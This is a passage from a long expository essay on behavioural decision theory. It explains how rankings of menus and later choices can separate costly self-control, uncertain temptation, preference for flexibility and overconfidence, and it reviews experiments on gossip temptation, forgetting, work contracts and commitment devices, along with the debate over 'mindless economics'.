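This solves the problem of the diner who likes steak on some days and salad on others. Her menu ranking determined only probability times utility, which was 3 for each mood. If she orders steak from {steak, salad} a quarter of the time, the probability of a steak mood is ¼, so steak is worth 3 ÷ ¼ = 12 to her in a steak mood and salad is worth 3 ÷ ¾ = 4 in a salad mood. Missing steak when she craves it is therefore three times as bad for her as missing salad when she craves that. Her lunches alone would have given us the probabilities but not how much she minds missing the dish she wants.

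But the calculation assumes that she expects each taste with the right frequency, which the two conditions don't test. They check only whether the tastes she foresees are the ones she turns out to have. Suppose she believes that both moods are equally likely and values the dish she craves at 6 in either mood, but is in fact in a steak mood only a quarter of the time. Her menu ranking and her lunches are the same as before, so both conditions hold, and the observer again concludes that the utilities are 12 and 4, when they are really 6 and 6. The uniqueness result holds because Ahn and Sarver assume that her beliefs match the frequencies of her choices. Their proof shows that as long as the foreseen and actual tastes are the same, we can always rescale the utilities to make this assumption fit her behaviour.

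Tastes that she fails to foresee altogether are easier to detect. Suppose she sees no point in adding soup to {steak, salad}, yet orders soup on a tenth of her visits, and not merely to break ties. This violates the second condition but not the first. Ahn and Sarver prove that the first condition alone holds exactly when her data fit a model in which the tastes she foresees are some or all of the tastes she has. We can tell from her lunches how often she is in the mood for soup, but not how strongly she wants it, because she didn't take that mood into account when she ranked the menus.

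Ahn and Sarver acknowledge a practical problem. After ordering soup once or twice, she will probably realise that she sometimes wants it, and her ranking of menus will change. The observer has to record her ranking before she learns this, and then see enough of her lunches to detect the taste missing from her ranking.

The opposite failure occurs when a diner values options that she never orders. The woman who just likes having a wide range of dishes available may order steak every time. Her orders easily distinguish her from the uncertain diner, who ranks menus the same way but orders steak half the time. But they don't distinguish her from someone who wrongly expects to want salad on some days. Ahn and Sarver mention both possibilities, a love of freedom and a mistaken forecast, and neither choices between menus nor choices from them favour one over the other.

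### Why costly resistance doesn't fit

If larger menus are never worse and adding options never makes the existing ones more likely to be chosen, Ahn and Sarver's first condition is equivalent to one they call *consequentialism*. Under consequentialism, a person is indifferent between two menus whenever she would choose the same things from them with the same frequencies, so options she never chooses can't affect how much she likes a menu.

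The self-control model violates consequentialism. The salad eater who always resists the burger orders salad from both {salad} and {salad, burger}, but she values the first menu at 4 and the second at only 3. The random Strotz model satisfies consequentialism, because a person in that model values a menu only for what she will eat from it.

Expected regret can violate consequentialism, just as the effort of resisting temptation can. The diner who expected to regret her choice between fish and curry valued either dish alone at 2 and the two-item menu at 1. Neither dish tempts her, yet the gap is 1, the same as for the salad eater who always resists. A positive gap can therefore count against the Strotz model without showing that the person is exercising self-control.

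### What if she predicts her own choices wrongly?

So far we have mostly assumed *correct anticipation*, meaning that she actually makes the choices she expects to make. Dekel and Lipman add this as an explicit hypothesis when they combine the two kinds of data. Without it, we can no longer use her lunch choices to tell their two models apart.

Suppose a woman's later self maximises v + Au. In the morning she believes that A is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, but in fact A is always 1. By Dekel and Lipman's Theorem 1, her belief makes her rank every menu as the self-control person does. At lunch, both maximise v + u. They therefore make the same choices between menus in the morning and from any menu at lunch, although one struggles against temptation and the other is just too pessimistic about herself. Dekel and Lipman don't state this, but it follows directly from Theorem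 1.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose someone expects to resist the burger every day at a cost of 1, so she values {salad, burger} at 3. But on a quarter of days the craving overwhelms her and she eats the burger. Her valuation of this menu and her choices from it then match those of someone who never resists and knows how often she will give in.

| What she expects | What happens | Expects to order salad | Orders salad | Value of {salad, burger} | Gap |
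|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To resist every day, at a cost | She does | 100% | 100% | 3 | 1 |
| To give in sometimes | She never does | 75% | 100% | 3 | 1 |
| To resist every day, at a cost | She sometimes gives in | 100% | 75% | 3 | 0 |
| To give in sometimes | She does | 75% | 75% | 3 | 0 |

The gap is the loss she expects from resisting plus the amount by which her lunches turn out better than she expected. This amount is negative if she is overconfident. The second woman in the table has a gap of 0 + (4 − 3) = 1, and the third has a gap of 1 + (3 − 4) = 0.

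The direction of people's mistakes therefore matters. If they tend to be overconfident, their mistakes shrink the gap, so a positive gap is a cautious estimate of the loss they expect from resisting. Only pessimism can create a gap when people expect no such loss. Some field evidence points to overconfidence. Sarver's lecture slides, *Behavioral Characterizations of Naivete* (2024), list studies of people who waste money on gym memberships or who sign contracts to stop smoking and then smoke and lose their deposits. This makes the pessimistic woman seem unusual, though any particular person could still be like her.

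We could also ask her how often she expects to order the salad. In the table, the pessimist would answer 75% and the woman who resists would answer 100%. Her answer would be a third kind of data, and unlike her choices, it might be careless or flatter her.

### Measuring overconfidence

Economists call a person *naive* if she overestimates how well she will behave, and *sophisticated* if she predicts her behaviour correctly. *Behavioural Characterizations of Naivete for Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Ahn, Iijima and colleagues, 2019) defines both terms using only her ranking of menus and her choices from them. She is sophisticated if she finds every menu exactly as good as a commitment to her average choice from it, and naive if she likes every menu at least as much as that commitment. The gap is therefore always zero for a sophisticated person and never positive for a naive one.

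The salad eater's sister, who gives in to the burger half the time, would be naive if she believed that she gave in only a quarter of the time. She would value {salad, burger} at 3, although her average choice is worth 2, so her gap would be −1. If temptation is certain and she always gives in to it, a theorem in Sarver's slides states that she is naive exactly when the later self she expects is a compromise between u and her actual later self. (There is an exception when her actual later self wants the exact reverse of u, since no forecast could then be too pessimistic.)

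Sarver gives an example in which the size of the error in a person's beliefs is a bad measure of her naivety. Two savers each have one unit of money and now care equally about spending it soon and spending it later. When the time comes, each will value a unit of later spending at only β units of immediate spending. The first believes her β will be 0.9, but it will be 0. The second believes hers will be 0.98, but it will be 0.9. They can lock the money away at 2% interest or keep it in an open account that pays 3%.

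The first saver sees that 0.9 × 1.03 is less than 1, so she expects to spend the money if she can. She locks it away and ends up with 1.02. The second sees that 0.98 × 1.03 is more than 1, so she expects to save and keeps the open account. But 0.9 × 1.03 is less than 1, so she spends everything at once and gets 1. The first saver misjudged herself much more but ended up with more. Sarver therefore calls one person more naive than another only if she turns down every helpful commitment that the other turns down. By this standard, neither saver is more naive.

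These definitions don't fix the gap test, because they require consequentialism. Sarver points out that costly self-control violates this requirement, and refers to a 2020 paper by Ahn, Iijima and Sarver for definitions that suit people with self-control. An observer can't use a single gap to measure both overconfidence and the cost of resisting temptation. Measuring overconfidence requires the assumption that resisting has no cost, while an observer who wants to measure that cost has to assume that the person predicts her choices correctly.

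We can avoid this problem if temptation is certain. In both the ordinary Strotz model and the ordinary self-control model, a woman who prefers {salad, burger} to {burger} must expect to order the salad. If she then orders the burger, she has misjudged herself, whichever model is right. This inference fails when temptation is uncertain, because she may have correctly expected to give in on some days.

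### People who choose their own menus

Testing any of these models also requires seeing how people choose from menus they would rather have avoided. In ordinary life, people pick their own restaurants, so the diners we see at restaurants with tempting menus are mostly those who didn't mind the temptation.

Suppose two equally large groups of diners all sometimes give in to temptation, never struggle to resist it, and correctly predict what they will choose. The first group orders the burger from {salad, burger} 10% of the time and values the menu at 3.6. The second orders it 40% of the time and values the menu at 2.4. The salad bar next door is worth only 3 to everyone because it is noisy, so the first group goes to the restaurant with burgers and the second goes to the salad bar.

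An observer who surveys everyone will find that {salad, burger} is worth 3 on average. But only the first group orders from that menu, and 90% of their lunches are salads, which makes the average choice worth 3.6. The observer would find a gap of 0.6 and conclude that people use self-control to resist burgers, although nobody in the example does. The observer could make the same mistake about one person if she goes to the salad bar on the days when she feels weak.

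Wang (2026), in *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus*, shows how severe this problem can be. Suppose half the customers of a food-delivery app prefer a sushi restaurant and half prefer a pizzeria. A second, expensive sushi restaurant joins, and nobody orders from it. The app shows it to 90% of the sushi lovers and 10% of the pizza lovers. Of the customers who see only the two original restaurants, 10% order from the original sushi restaurant, compared with 90% of those who also see the new one. Every customer still orders from the same favourite as before, but the difference makes it look as if the expensive restaurant made the original one more attractive.

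Wang proves that once menus can depend on people's tastes, *any* pattern of choices fits a population in which everyone has a fixed ranking and picks the best option available. If 30% of the people with a certain menu choose soup, suppose that those people like soup best of all. The same can be done for every other dish and menu. The theorem allows any relationship between tastes and menus, so it applies whether people select their own menus or get them from an app. The first of Gul and Pesendorfer's four conditions, that extra options never make an existing one more popular, can therefore no longer be used to test the model.

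The choices still give us some information if we also know how many people faced each menu. In the delivery example, half the customers see each list. Across both lists, exactly half of all customers picked the original sushi place over the pizzeria. If the app showed all three restaurants to everybody, between 45% and 50% would order from the original sushi place. We can't be more precise because the 5% of customers who chose it from the shorter list might have preferred the new restaurant if they had seen it.

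Wang also finds conditions under which the answer is unique. The observer needs data from several markets where tastes differ enough. The rule that matches people to menus must be the same in every market, and a person's tastes may affect whether she is matched to a menu only through what she would choose from it. An app that uses one algorithm in many cities might satisfy this requirement. It probably fails when diners avoid a restaurant because they dread the effort of resisting its burgers, since two people who would both order the salad there may feel very differently about going.

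An experimenter can avoid the problem by asking people to rank menus and then usually assigning one at random. People have a reason to rank honestly as long as they have some chance of getting the menu they ranked first. Because most assignments are random, the experimenter also sees what people order from each menu, including those who would have avoided it.

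## What have experiments on menu choice found?

Three experiments have compared people's rankings of menus with their later choices by sometimes giving participants a menu regardless of what they had asked for. One studied temptation, one studied forgetting, and one studied how much work people feel like doing.

### A story that many people would rather not read

Toussaert needed a temptation that participants couldn't easily satisfy after leaving the laboratory, so she used gossip rather than internet surfing. Each of her 120 participants at New York University wrote down something incredible that had happened to them. An assistant picked the most entertaining story, and the experimenter opened the envelope containing it in front of everyone and looked surprised.

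Participants then learned that they would spend up to an hour (in fact 45 minutes) watching a four-digit number that changed every second. At five unpredictable moments they would have to give the last number, and each correct answer would earn them $2. Anyone who read the story during the task would be paid for only four of the five answers, chosen at random.

Participants ranked three menus, with ties allowed. With {work}, a participant couldn't open the story. With {story}, she got the story and the lower pay for certain. With {work, story}, she could decide during the task. After the ranking, the computer gave each participant {work, story} with probability ½, regardless of her ranking. Otherwise it drew one of the three menus at random, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% for her first, second and third choices if she had reported no ties. It was therefore in her interest to rank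 the menus honestly, and Toussaert could still observe people who preferred {work} but received {work, story}.

The weakness of this method is that a participant who is indifferent between two menus loses nothing by ranking one above the other. Toussaert therefore also asked how much money (up to 50 cents) or how many extra minutes on the task (up to ten) participants would spend to swap a lower-ranked menu for a higher-ranked one. She then reclassified everyone, treating a menu as strictly better only if the person would spend money or time to get it.

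| Ranking, best menu first | What it suggests | People, by ranking | People, by payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| {work}, {work, story}, {story} | Self-control, or giving in sometimes | 43 | 28 |
| {work} above the other two, which tie | Certain to give in | 3 | 3 |
| {work} and {work, story} tie, then {story} | No temptation | 11 | 36 |
| {work, story}, {work}, {story} | Flexibility | 25 | 13 |
| {work, story}, {story}, {work} | Flexibility | 9 | 7 |
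| Any other | | 29 | 33 |

The first row is the salad eater's ranking, which describes 36% of participants by the first method and 23% by the second. There are 13 possible rankings, so someone ranking at random would produce this one 7.7% of the time. The ordinary Strotz model, in which people are certain to give in, fits only three participants.

In the end, 87 people received the menu {work, story}. Of the 27 who had the ranking in the first row, only one read the story, compared with 15 of the other 60.

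### Were they resisting, or afraid of giving in?

A person with the first ranking might expect to resist with effort, or might expect to give in some of the time. Toussaert knew of Dekel and Lipman's result that no ranking can distinguish the two, so she also collected beliefs. She paid participants $2 for correctly guessing whether someone with the same ranking would read the story, because paying them to predict their own behaviour would have given them a reason to make the prediction come true. Of the 43 people in the first row, 42 guessed that this person wouldn't read it.

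Toussaert concludes that the chance of giving in would have to be very close to zero, which makes costly resistance the better explanation. But a yes-or-no guess can't reveal small chances, because someone who thinks there is a 10% risk of reading the story should still guess "no". When she asked the same 43 people about themselves on a five-point scale, 28 answered "very unlikely", 12 "quite unlikely", two "unsure" and one "very likely", so about a third expressed some doubt.

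We can use the payments for a rough version of the gap test from the previous section. The 43 people would pay 14 cents on average to replace {work, story} with {work}, and 31 cents to replace {story} with {work, story}. (Toussaert converted minutes into cents for those who paid in time.) Together the two swaps replace {story} with {work}, so getting the story for certain seems to be 45 cents worse than {work}. If a person loses nothing by resisting, {work, story} is worse than {work} only because she might give in, and she must think the chance of that is 14/45, or 31%. Only one in 27 gave in, so most of the 14 cents seems to be what people lose by resisting.

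But this calculation is fragile because nobody could offer more than 50 cents for a swap, while reading the story costs up to $2 in lost pay. If people would have paid $2 to avoid getting the story for certain, 14 cents implies a chance of only 7%. One reader out of 27 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 19%, which includes 7% but not 31%. Similarly, Toussaert estimates that what participants expected to lose by reading the story was, on average, very close to what they paid to remove it.

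The better evidence comes from comparing people within the group of 43. People who said they were interested in the story offered 20 cents on average to remove it, against 7 cents from the rest, as we would expect if they were paying to avoid a struggle. People who expressed some doubt that they would resist the story offered 13 cents on average, and those who expressed none offered 15, although the doubters should have offered more if people were paying because they might give in. The difference between interested people and the rest remains when Toussaert controls for beliefs, and in that comparison the more confident people pay slightly more to remove the story.

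This separates the two explanations if people report their beliefs and curiosity accurately. I find it fairly persuasive, but it is based on 43 people, and Toussaert herself urges caution. The correlation between payment and beliefs could plausibly be anywhere from −0.37 to 0.23.

She also tested whether resisting the story made people do worse at the task. Among people who had to work with the story available, 32% answered all five prompts correctly, compared with 52% of those with {work}. Menus were assigned at random given a person's ranking, but people who ranked {work} first were more likely to get it. Adjusting for this leaves a difference of 19 percentage points, which is only marginally significant. The drop was concentrated among people who would have contradicted their earlier ranking or forecast by reading the story.

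On average, people with the story available gave 0.4 fewer correct answers, worth about 80 cents. If this effect is real, the cost of resisting could be lost earnings rather than an unpleasant struggle. Someone who foresaw the loss could pay to remove the story even if she didn't mind resisting it.

### How many of these rankings are real?

Comparing participants with someone who ranks menus at random makes the results look more reliable than they are, because real mistakes are rarely spread evenly over all 13 rankings. A participant who has no interest in the story, for example, should be indifferent between {work} and {work, story}, and rank {story} last. If she breaks the tie in favour of {work}, her ranking falls in the first row of the table and she looks like someone struggling with temptation. If she breaks it in favour of {work, story}, she looks like someone who values flexibility.

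If *all* 68 people with one of these two rankings were indifferent and broke the tie by tossing a coin, we would expect 34 on each side. The actual split was 43 to 25. Coin tosses would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in 25. So they probably don't explain all 68 rankings, but they could account for a good part of the 43.

The payment questions help, though they have the same problem on a smaller scale. The lowest price was one cent, so an indifferent person who answered carelessly could only err by paying too much. Of the 19 people who had reported a tie for first place, six were willing to pay for one of the tied menus anyway. If all 43 had been indifferent, about 14 would have paid at that rate, but 25 did. The curious also paid more than the rest, which careless answers wouldn't produce. The self-control ranking therefore seems to be real for some participants, but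 it is hard to put the share much above 23%, Toussaert's cautious estimate.

### People who expect too much of themselves

In Toussaert's experiment, the people who expected to resist almost always did. Le Yaouanq (2015), in *Anticipating preference reversals*, found the opposite for a different kind of lapse, forgetting. Participants, workers on the online labour market Mechanical Turk, could earn 40 cents a day for ten days by logging in to a website. They got no reminders and earned nothing on days they forgot.

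This has the same structure as a menu problem. Everybody prefers 40 cents to nothing, and a person who forgets to log in acts as if her later self had preferred nothing. The random Strotz model applies because it specifies only how often the later self's choice differs from what the person wants, whatever the reason.

Before the ten days began, Le Yaouanq offered each participant a different rule for one of the days, which the computer would pick at random. Under this rule she would receive the 40 cents with some fixed probability, whether or not she logged in. She answered for every probability from 0 to 100% in steps of five. Someone who expects to remember 80% of the time should accept any probability above 80% and refuse any below it, so the point where she switches reveals her forecast. The other nine days, which kept the original rule, showed how well she actually remembered. (Le Yaouanq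 recorded the log-ins on all ten days, since nobody knew which day had the different rule.)

Le Yaouanq analysed 171 people after excluding 18 who failed a comprehension test or gave inconsistent answers. On average, participants acted as if they would remember to log in between 82% and 86% of the time, but they remembered 58% of the time. 56% of them overestimated how often they would remember, 29% were right and 15% underestimated it. Of the 50 who were right, all but one either logged in every day or never did. Of the 110 who missed at least one day, 86% had been overconfident.

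Ten days is a short record, so a good forecaster could look naive by chance. If we treat the days as independent, 35% of participants made errors too large to attribute to chance. But the days may not be independent, because someone who forgets the experiment on Monday may forget it altogether.

Le Yaouanq allows for the possibility that each apparently overconfident person was just unlucky. Someone who forecasts that she will remember to log in on 80% of days, but does so on only half, may have correctly believed that she had a 60% chance of logging in every day and a 40% chance of logging in on half the days. Those beliefs average to 80%, so her forecast would have been right. This could explain most individual cases, but it is implausible that so many people were unlucky at once. Even after allowing for bad luck in this way, Le Yaouanq rejects any hypothesis that fewer than 47% of participants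 were naive.

The inference also assumes that people care only about their chance of getting the money. If logging in is a nuisance, they should accept the fixed probability more readily, which would make them look less confident than they are. An expected cost of resisting has the same effect, as we saw in the previous section, and neither bias undermines the finding of overconfidence. But if people like to earn money by their own efforts, or don't trust a computer's draw, they would turn down good offers and look overconfident when they weren't. I doubt this could explain an average error of 51 percentage points among those classed as naive, but it might explain some of the smaller errors.

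The result agrees with a 2011 study by Ericson, which Le Yaouanq describes. Participants could claim $20 by sending an email several months later. Their choices implied that they thought they had a 76% chance of remembering, but 53% of them did.

These results are compatible with Toussaert's. Her participants predicted what they would do within two hours, in a room with nothing else to distract them, and she suggests that both features made prediction easier. Forgetting also differs from giving in to temptation. But the gap test assumes that people who forecast well in one setting will do so in another, and the two experiments together make that assumption risky.

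### Paying to keep options open

The third experiment tested the theory of uncertain tastes. In *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice: an Experimental Analysis*, Dean and McNeill (2014) hired people on Mechanical Turk to add pairs of three-digit numbers. A Low contract paid 20 cents for 20 sums, and a High contract paid 40 cents for 50. A Flex contract combined the other two into a menu that offered both targets.

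Each participant worked under all three contracts in random order, then chose between pairs of contracts for a final session. Dean and McNeill added small side payments to one contract or the other to see whether participants would give up at least a cent to get the contract they wanted.

Of 239 participants, 115 failed basic checks, such as preferring an extra 50 cents to any contract under discussion. Among the 124 who remained:

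| Type | Share of participants | Share if people answered each question at random |
|---|---|---|
| Would pay for Flex over both Low and High | 35% | 6% |
| Settled on one target | 32% | 6% |
| Indifferent | 19% | 13% |
| Preferred a smaller menu | 6% | 16% |
| Inconsistent | 9% | 59% |

Only 6% of participants chose to remove an option, and they may not have meant it. If three in eight participants had answered at random, that would have been enough to produce the 6%. Careless answers can also look like a desire for flexibility. When Dean and McNeill included the people who had failed the checks, the share wanting flexibility rose from 35% to 43%.

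They also tested Ahn and Sarver's two conditions, which are roughly that people should use the options they pay for and pay for the options they use. Dean (2022) gives the results in the lecture slides *Temptation and Self Control*. Among people who would pay for Flex over High, 37% did the 20 sums when they had the Flex contract, compared with 9% of everyone else. Among people who would pay for Flex over Low, 77% did the 50 sums, compared with 42% of everyone else. On the second condition, 83% of those who did 20 sums under Flex would pay for it over High, and 71% of those who did 50 would pay for it over Low. These figures rise to 96% and 83% when people who were indifferent between contracts are excluded.

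The results fit the theory fairly well, but much of this fit would appear even if nobody's tastes were uncertain. For example, a woman who always wants to do 50 sums will pay for Flex over Low and then do 50 sums. The people who matter for the theory would pay for Flex over both of the others, and Dean and McNeill report that this group made substantial use of both targets.

Even for this group, the researchers saw each person work under Flex only once before that person chose. They therefore had to pool people with the same ranking and assume that each person's choices would vary across days in the same way that choices varied across people in the group. The pooled data would look the same if that assumption were false and half the group always did 20 sums, the other half always did 50, and all of them wrongly thought they might change their minds.

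The test also assumes that tastes don't change during the experiment. Participants did their sums first and ranked the contracts afterwards, perhaps when they were tired of arithmetic. That could explain why some people did 50 sums under Flex but wouldn't then pay to keep the option.

Dean and McNeill's last treatment avoids some of these problems by creating the uncertainty. They let a random draw decide whether the high target would be 30 sums or 70, and announced the result only after participants had chosen a contract. The extra money is easy to earn if the target is 30, but many people would rather settle for the low target if it is 70, so a contract that offers both the low and high targets becomes more useful. More people wanted flexibility under this treatment, as the theory predicts, which is good evidence that uncertainty can make people want larger menus. It can't show that people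 in the main experiment wanted flexibility because they were uncertain about their own mood, though Dean and McNeill did check one rival explanation, that people doubted they could finish in time. Few participants came close to the time limit, and those who did were somewhat less likely to want flexibility.

### Why do people sign up for commitment?

Outside the laboratory, economists have offered people commitment devices such as locked savings accounts and deposits they lose if they smoke. In the studies collected in Dean's slides, the share of people who accepted a device that removes options ranged from 4% to 93%, with an average of 45%. For devices that penalise failure, the range was 11% to 73%. Hardly any of these devices existed before economists invented them, which casts some doubt on whether almost half the population wants one.

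Some of the demand for commitment may be noise. Suppose a gym member has to choose between $80 for certain and $80 only if she goes to the gym often enough. The second offer can never pay more, so choosing it seems to show that she wants to bind herself. But if she expects to go often enough anyway, she is nearly indifferent between the offers, and a moment's inattention is enough to make her choose the second. Her choice can only show a wish for commitment or the lack of one, so her mistakes all count as evidence that she wants commitment.

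*Who Chooses Commitment?*, a 2022 study by Carrera, Royer, Stehr, Sydnor and Taubinsky, tested demand for commitment by offering gym members contracts to go more often and contracts to go *less* often. About half of those who accepted a contract to go more also accepted one to go less. This is very difficult to explain by temptation, because someone who fears skipping the gym has no reason to penalise herself for going. The study also found that making people more aware of their self-control problems reduced their demand for the contracts, although according to the theory such awareness creates that demand.

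Checking both directions assumes that people have stable aims, so that nobody wants to go more often when answering one question and less often when answering the next. If that modest assumption holds, the check shows that accepting a contract is, on its own, poor evidence that someone wants commitment.

Choices between lotteries are noisy as well. Expected utility implies that nobody strictly prefers a mixture of two lotteries to both of them, yet people in experiments often choose mixtures. Adeney (2026) found that a real taste for mixing fitted less than 15% of the observations, whereas choice that varies at random fitted about 75%. A single answer about menus may therefore not reveal a strict preference either.

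Participants may also ask for a restriction because they guess that the researcher approves of self-restraint and want to look sensible. Toussaert's participants could easily have guessed what her experiment was about from the procedure with the envelope. Her design was double-blind, so nobody could tell who had read the story, which removed one reason to resist it for show. But participants may still have wanted to look sensible when they gave their rankings beforehand.

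Offering opposite contracts detects only some of this politeness. People who agree to whatever the researcher offers will accept both contracts, but those who want to seem virtuous will accept only the contract to go more, as people with a real self-control problem would.

Charging for commitment should discourage people from choosing it out of either kind of politeness. In a 2015 experiment by Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger that Toussaert discusses, 59% of participants chose commitment when it was free, and almost nobody did at a price of 25 cents. Most of those who chose it for free may never have wanted it. Toussaert considered another explanation, that people are reluctant to spend money on commitment but willing to spend time. Her own results don't support it, since participants were about equally willing to give up time or money.

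The evidence conflicts on whether commitment attracts the people who need it. Toussaert cites a study of food choices by Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger in which people who committed to their earlier choices were less likely to have abandoned such choices before, and one by Royer, Stehr and Sydnor in which employees who committed to more exercise tended to be those who already exercised often. She suggests that avoiding temptation may itself take self-control, or that people with mild problems find them easier to admit. People who expect to resist temptation may also want to be spared the effort, as her laboratory results suggest. Other field studies find that commitment appeals more to people with worse self-control, but usually only slightly.

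The strongest field evidence that some demand for commitment is real comes from *Self-Control at Work* (2015) by Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan, which Dean describes in detail. The study followed 102 data-entry workers in Mysore, India, for eight months. They earned a fixed rate for each field they typed, and they worked harder as payday approached. In some weeks they could set themselves a daily target and receive only half pay if they missed it. This contract could never pay them more than the usual one, yet they chose it on 36% of the days they came to work.

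Having the option to choose the contract raised workers' output by about 120 fields a day, or roughly 2%. The workers whose output rose most before payday were the most likely to choose it, and they chose it more often as they gained experience. Random mistakes wouldn't be concentrated among those workers, and workers who chose the contract out of politeness would probably have stopped after losing half a day's pay a few times.

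Even so, the study doesn't show which kind of self-control problem the workers had. A worker who expects to slack off would want the penalty because it makes her type more. One who expects to keep typing, but only by constantly resisting the urge to stop, would want it because it makes stopping less attractive. Both would choose the same contract, and their output under it wouldn't show which problem each had before, because the penalty itself changes how they work.

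## When does it matter which mechanism is the true one?

The data-entry firm in Mysore could offer its penalty contract without knowing which self-control problem its workers had. Similarly, a restaurant that drops burgers to help the salad eater doesn't need to know whether she always makes the effort to resist the burger or gives in a quarter of the time. Under either account, her menu goes from {salad, burger}, worth 3 to her, to {salad}, worth 4, so she gains 1.

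### Changing the menu and changing the choosing

The same holds for any policy that in effect replaces one menu with another, because the two accounts give every menu the same value. A tax on burgers is such a policy, since we can treat the taxed burger as a new dish with u = −0.5, because she dislikes paying, and v = 0.5, because the price spoils some of its appeal. If she always resists, the menu is now worth 4 − 0.5 = 3.5. If her later self maximises v + Au, with A equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, she buys the burger when 0.5 − 0.5A exceeds 4A, that is, when A is below 1/9. The menu is then worth 8/9 × 4 − 1/9 × 0.5, which is also 3.5.

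Other people may need to know the mechanism even when the diner gains the same amount either way. The tax office would see a difference, because only one of these women ever pays the tax, and so would the cook who orders the burgers.

Now suppose a friend joins her for lunch. The burger is still on the menu and tempts her as much as before, but with the friend there she always orders the salad. If she used to give in a quarter of the time, the lunch is now worth 4 instead of 3. If she always resisted, its value doesn't change, because she still orders the salad and still struggles to resist the burger.

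The friend can even make her worse off. In one of the accounts that fit her menu ranking, she resists on most days, but on a fifth of days the burger tempts her with strength 5 and she eats it, so the menu is worth 0. If the friend gets her to order salad on those days, the menu is worth 4 − 5 = −1 instead, and its average value over all days falls from 3 to 2.8.

A pill that removed the strain of resisting without changing what she orders would help her most in the account where the friend is useless.

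| Account of the salad eater | Burger removed | Friend at lunch | Pill against strain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always resists | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Resists on most days | +1 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Never resists | +1 | +1 | 0 |

The friend column assumes she could still have the burger. If the friend physically kept it from her, she would in effect have the menu {salad} and gain 1 under every account. None of the formulas covers a dish she can see but can't order.

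Some real policies resemble the friend. Lipman and Pesendorfer describe Save More Tomorrow, a programme studied by Thaler and Benartzi in which employees agree in advance to save part of their next pay rise. Of those offered it, 78% joined, and 80% of those who joined were still in it after four rises. The programme raised their savings, but the figures don't show whether they stayed in it easily or by resisting the urge to leave. The benefit is smaller if they had to resist.

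### The case for ignoring the mechanism

Economists disagree about whether any of this is their business. Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, argued against neuroeconomics, a field that uses measurements of the brain to study economic choices. Pesendorfer, in *The Idea of Neuroeconomics*, a set of slides for a joint talk, gives a short version of the argument, and Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, spell out what it implies about the content of theories. We can put it in five steps:

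1. Disciplines ask different questions and use the same words for different things. Some neuroscientists trace risk aversion to fear responses in a part of the brain called the amygdala. For an economist, a person is risk averse if her utility function for money bends a certain way, which is a fact about the gambles she accepts.
2. Economic models assume nothing about the physiology of the brain and draw no conclusions about it.
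3. Evidence about the brain therefore can't refute them. Only evidence about choices can.
4. Two theories that predict the same choices therefore have the same economic content, whatever stories economists tell about them.
5. Economists *define* a person's welfare by what she would choose. Nobody can disprove a definition. A critic can only propose a better one, and neuroeconomists haven't.

Gul and Pesendorfer accept psychology as a source of ideas. The slides praise Kreps for starting from a psychological phenomenon, the wish for flexibility, and turning it into conditions on choices between menus. Readers can take his formula to describe a person with uncertain tastes, but only the conditions have empirical content.

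Kőszegi and Rabin modelled a person who compares each option with the one she expects to end up with and feels any shortfall as a loss. Pesendorfer states in his slides that this model allows exactly the same choices as one in which she compares options two at a time and her preferences may be circular (she may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A). On the behaviourist view, the feelings of loss then add nothing to the theory except that they allow circular preferences. Kőszegi and Rabin would reply that people do feel losses and that the point of the model was to capture this.

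The two accounts of the salad eater are still separate theories after step 4. They predict the same choices between menus but different choices at lunch, so even the strictest behaviourist should count them as two.

A behaviourist can also collect new kinds of choices. We could ask the salad eater in the morning how much she would give up to have the friend at lunch. She would give up as much as 1 if she expects to give in a quarter of the time, and nothing if she expects to resist. On the mixed account, she would give something up to keep the friend away. This question even separates the woman who resists with effort from the pessimist who wrongly expects to give in. Those two make the same choices between menus and from them, but only the pessimist would give something up to have the friend there, even though she doesn't need the friend.

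The theory of menus itself grew out of this strategy, which *Comments on “behavioral” decision theory* traces to Kreps's work in the late 1970s.

### Replies to Gul and Pesendorfer

An economist writing at Econlib (2006) accepts that results in one field can't contradict results in a field with a different subject, just as a study of cats can't disprove a theorem about prime numbers. But he complains that Gul and Pesendorfer come close to making economics and psychology separate subjects by definition. *The Methodologies of Neuroeconomics* more specifically accuses them of dismissing some variables in decision processing as irrelevant to economics while arbitrarily keeping others.

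In *How Not to Do Decision Theory*, Dekel and Lipman agree with Gul and Pesendorfer on more than one might expect, and they would sometimes ignore psychological facts on purpose. In their example, a person's choices fit two accounts. To make it concrete, let the two possible states of the world be rain and dry weather:

- She thinks dry weather has probability ¾ and values a dollar equally in any weather.
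- She thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely and values a dollar three times as much when it is dry.

On either account, she prefers a bet that pays $2 if it is dry and nothing if it rains to a sure $1. The first account easily explains this choice, because the bet pays $1.50 on average. On the second, the bet pays only $1 on average and is riskier than the sure dollar. If economists adopted that account, they would lose the useful rule that cautious people avoid risks that don't raise their average winnings. Dekel and Lipman would therefore keep the first account even if a psychologist somehow measured her utilities and found that the second was true.

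That seems right when we only want to predict her bets. It doesn't help with the salad eater's friend, because the convenient account may be wrong about whether to invite the friend.

Dekel and Lipman disagree with Gul and Pesendorfer about evidence other than choices. Gul and Pesendorfer think that requiring economic theories to fit brain scans as well as choices "places an unreasonable burden" on those theories. Dekel and Lipman reply that such evidence can help us choose between models when data on choices are scarce. If a model implies that people are swayed by one part of a form, and a camera shows that they never look at that part, we should doubt the model. Enough data on choices would also reveal the mistake, but we rarely have enough. Toussaert didn't, and used her participants' beliefs and curiosity as well as their choices.

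They also consider a black box that predicts every choice perfectly from the available options. We could use it to predict the effect of any one policy. But to find the best policy we would have to try them all, because we would have no idea where to look. Someone who knew that the salad eater suffers when resisting burgers would immediately think of hiding the burgers rather than inviting a friend.

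They take no side, however, on the salad eater's case. They discuss a dieter who ranks the menus as she does, and conclude that the overlap between the two models doesn't show which is more useful. One model leads us to ask how hard it is to resist temptation, and the other to ask how uncertain the temptation is.

Camerer goes further in defending neural data. According to Dekel and Lipman, he argues that economists studied only choices because they once couldn't observe how people make them, and that brain studies have removed that reason. A scan might show signs of effort on the days when the salad eater orders salad. But researchers would first have to show that those signs accompany the kind of effort she would pay to avoid, probably by comparing scans with choices or with what people say. Scans could then add to the other evidence but not replace it.

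### Are the mental states real?

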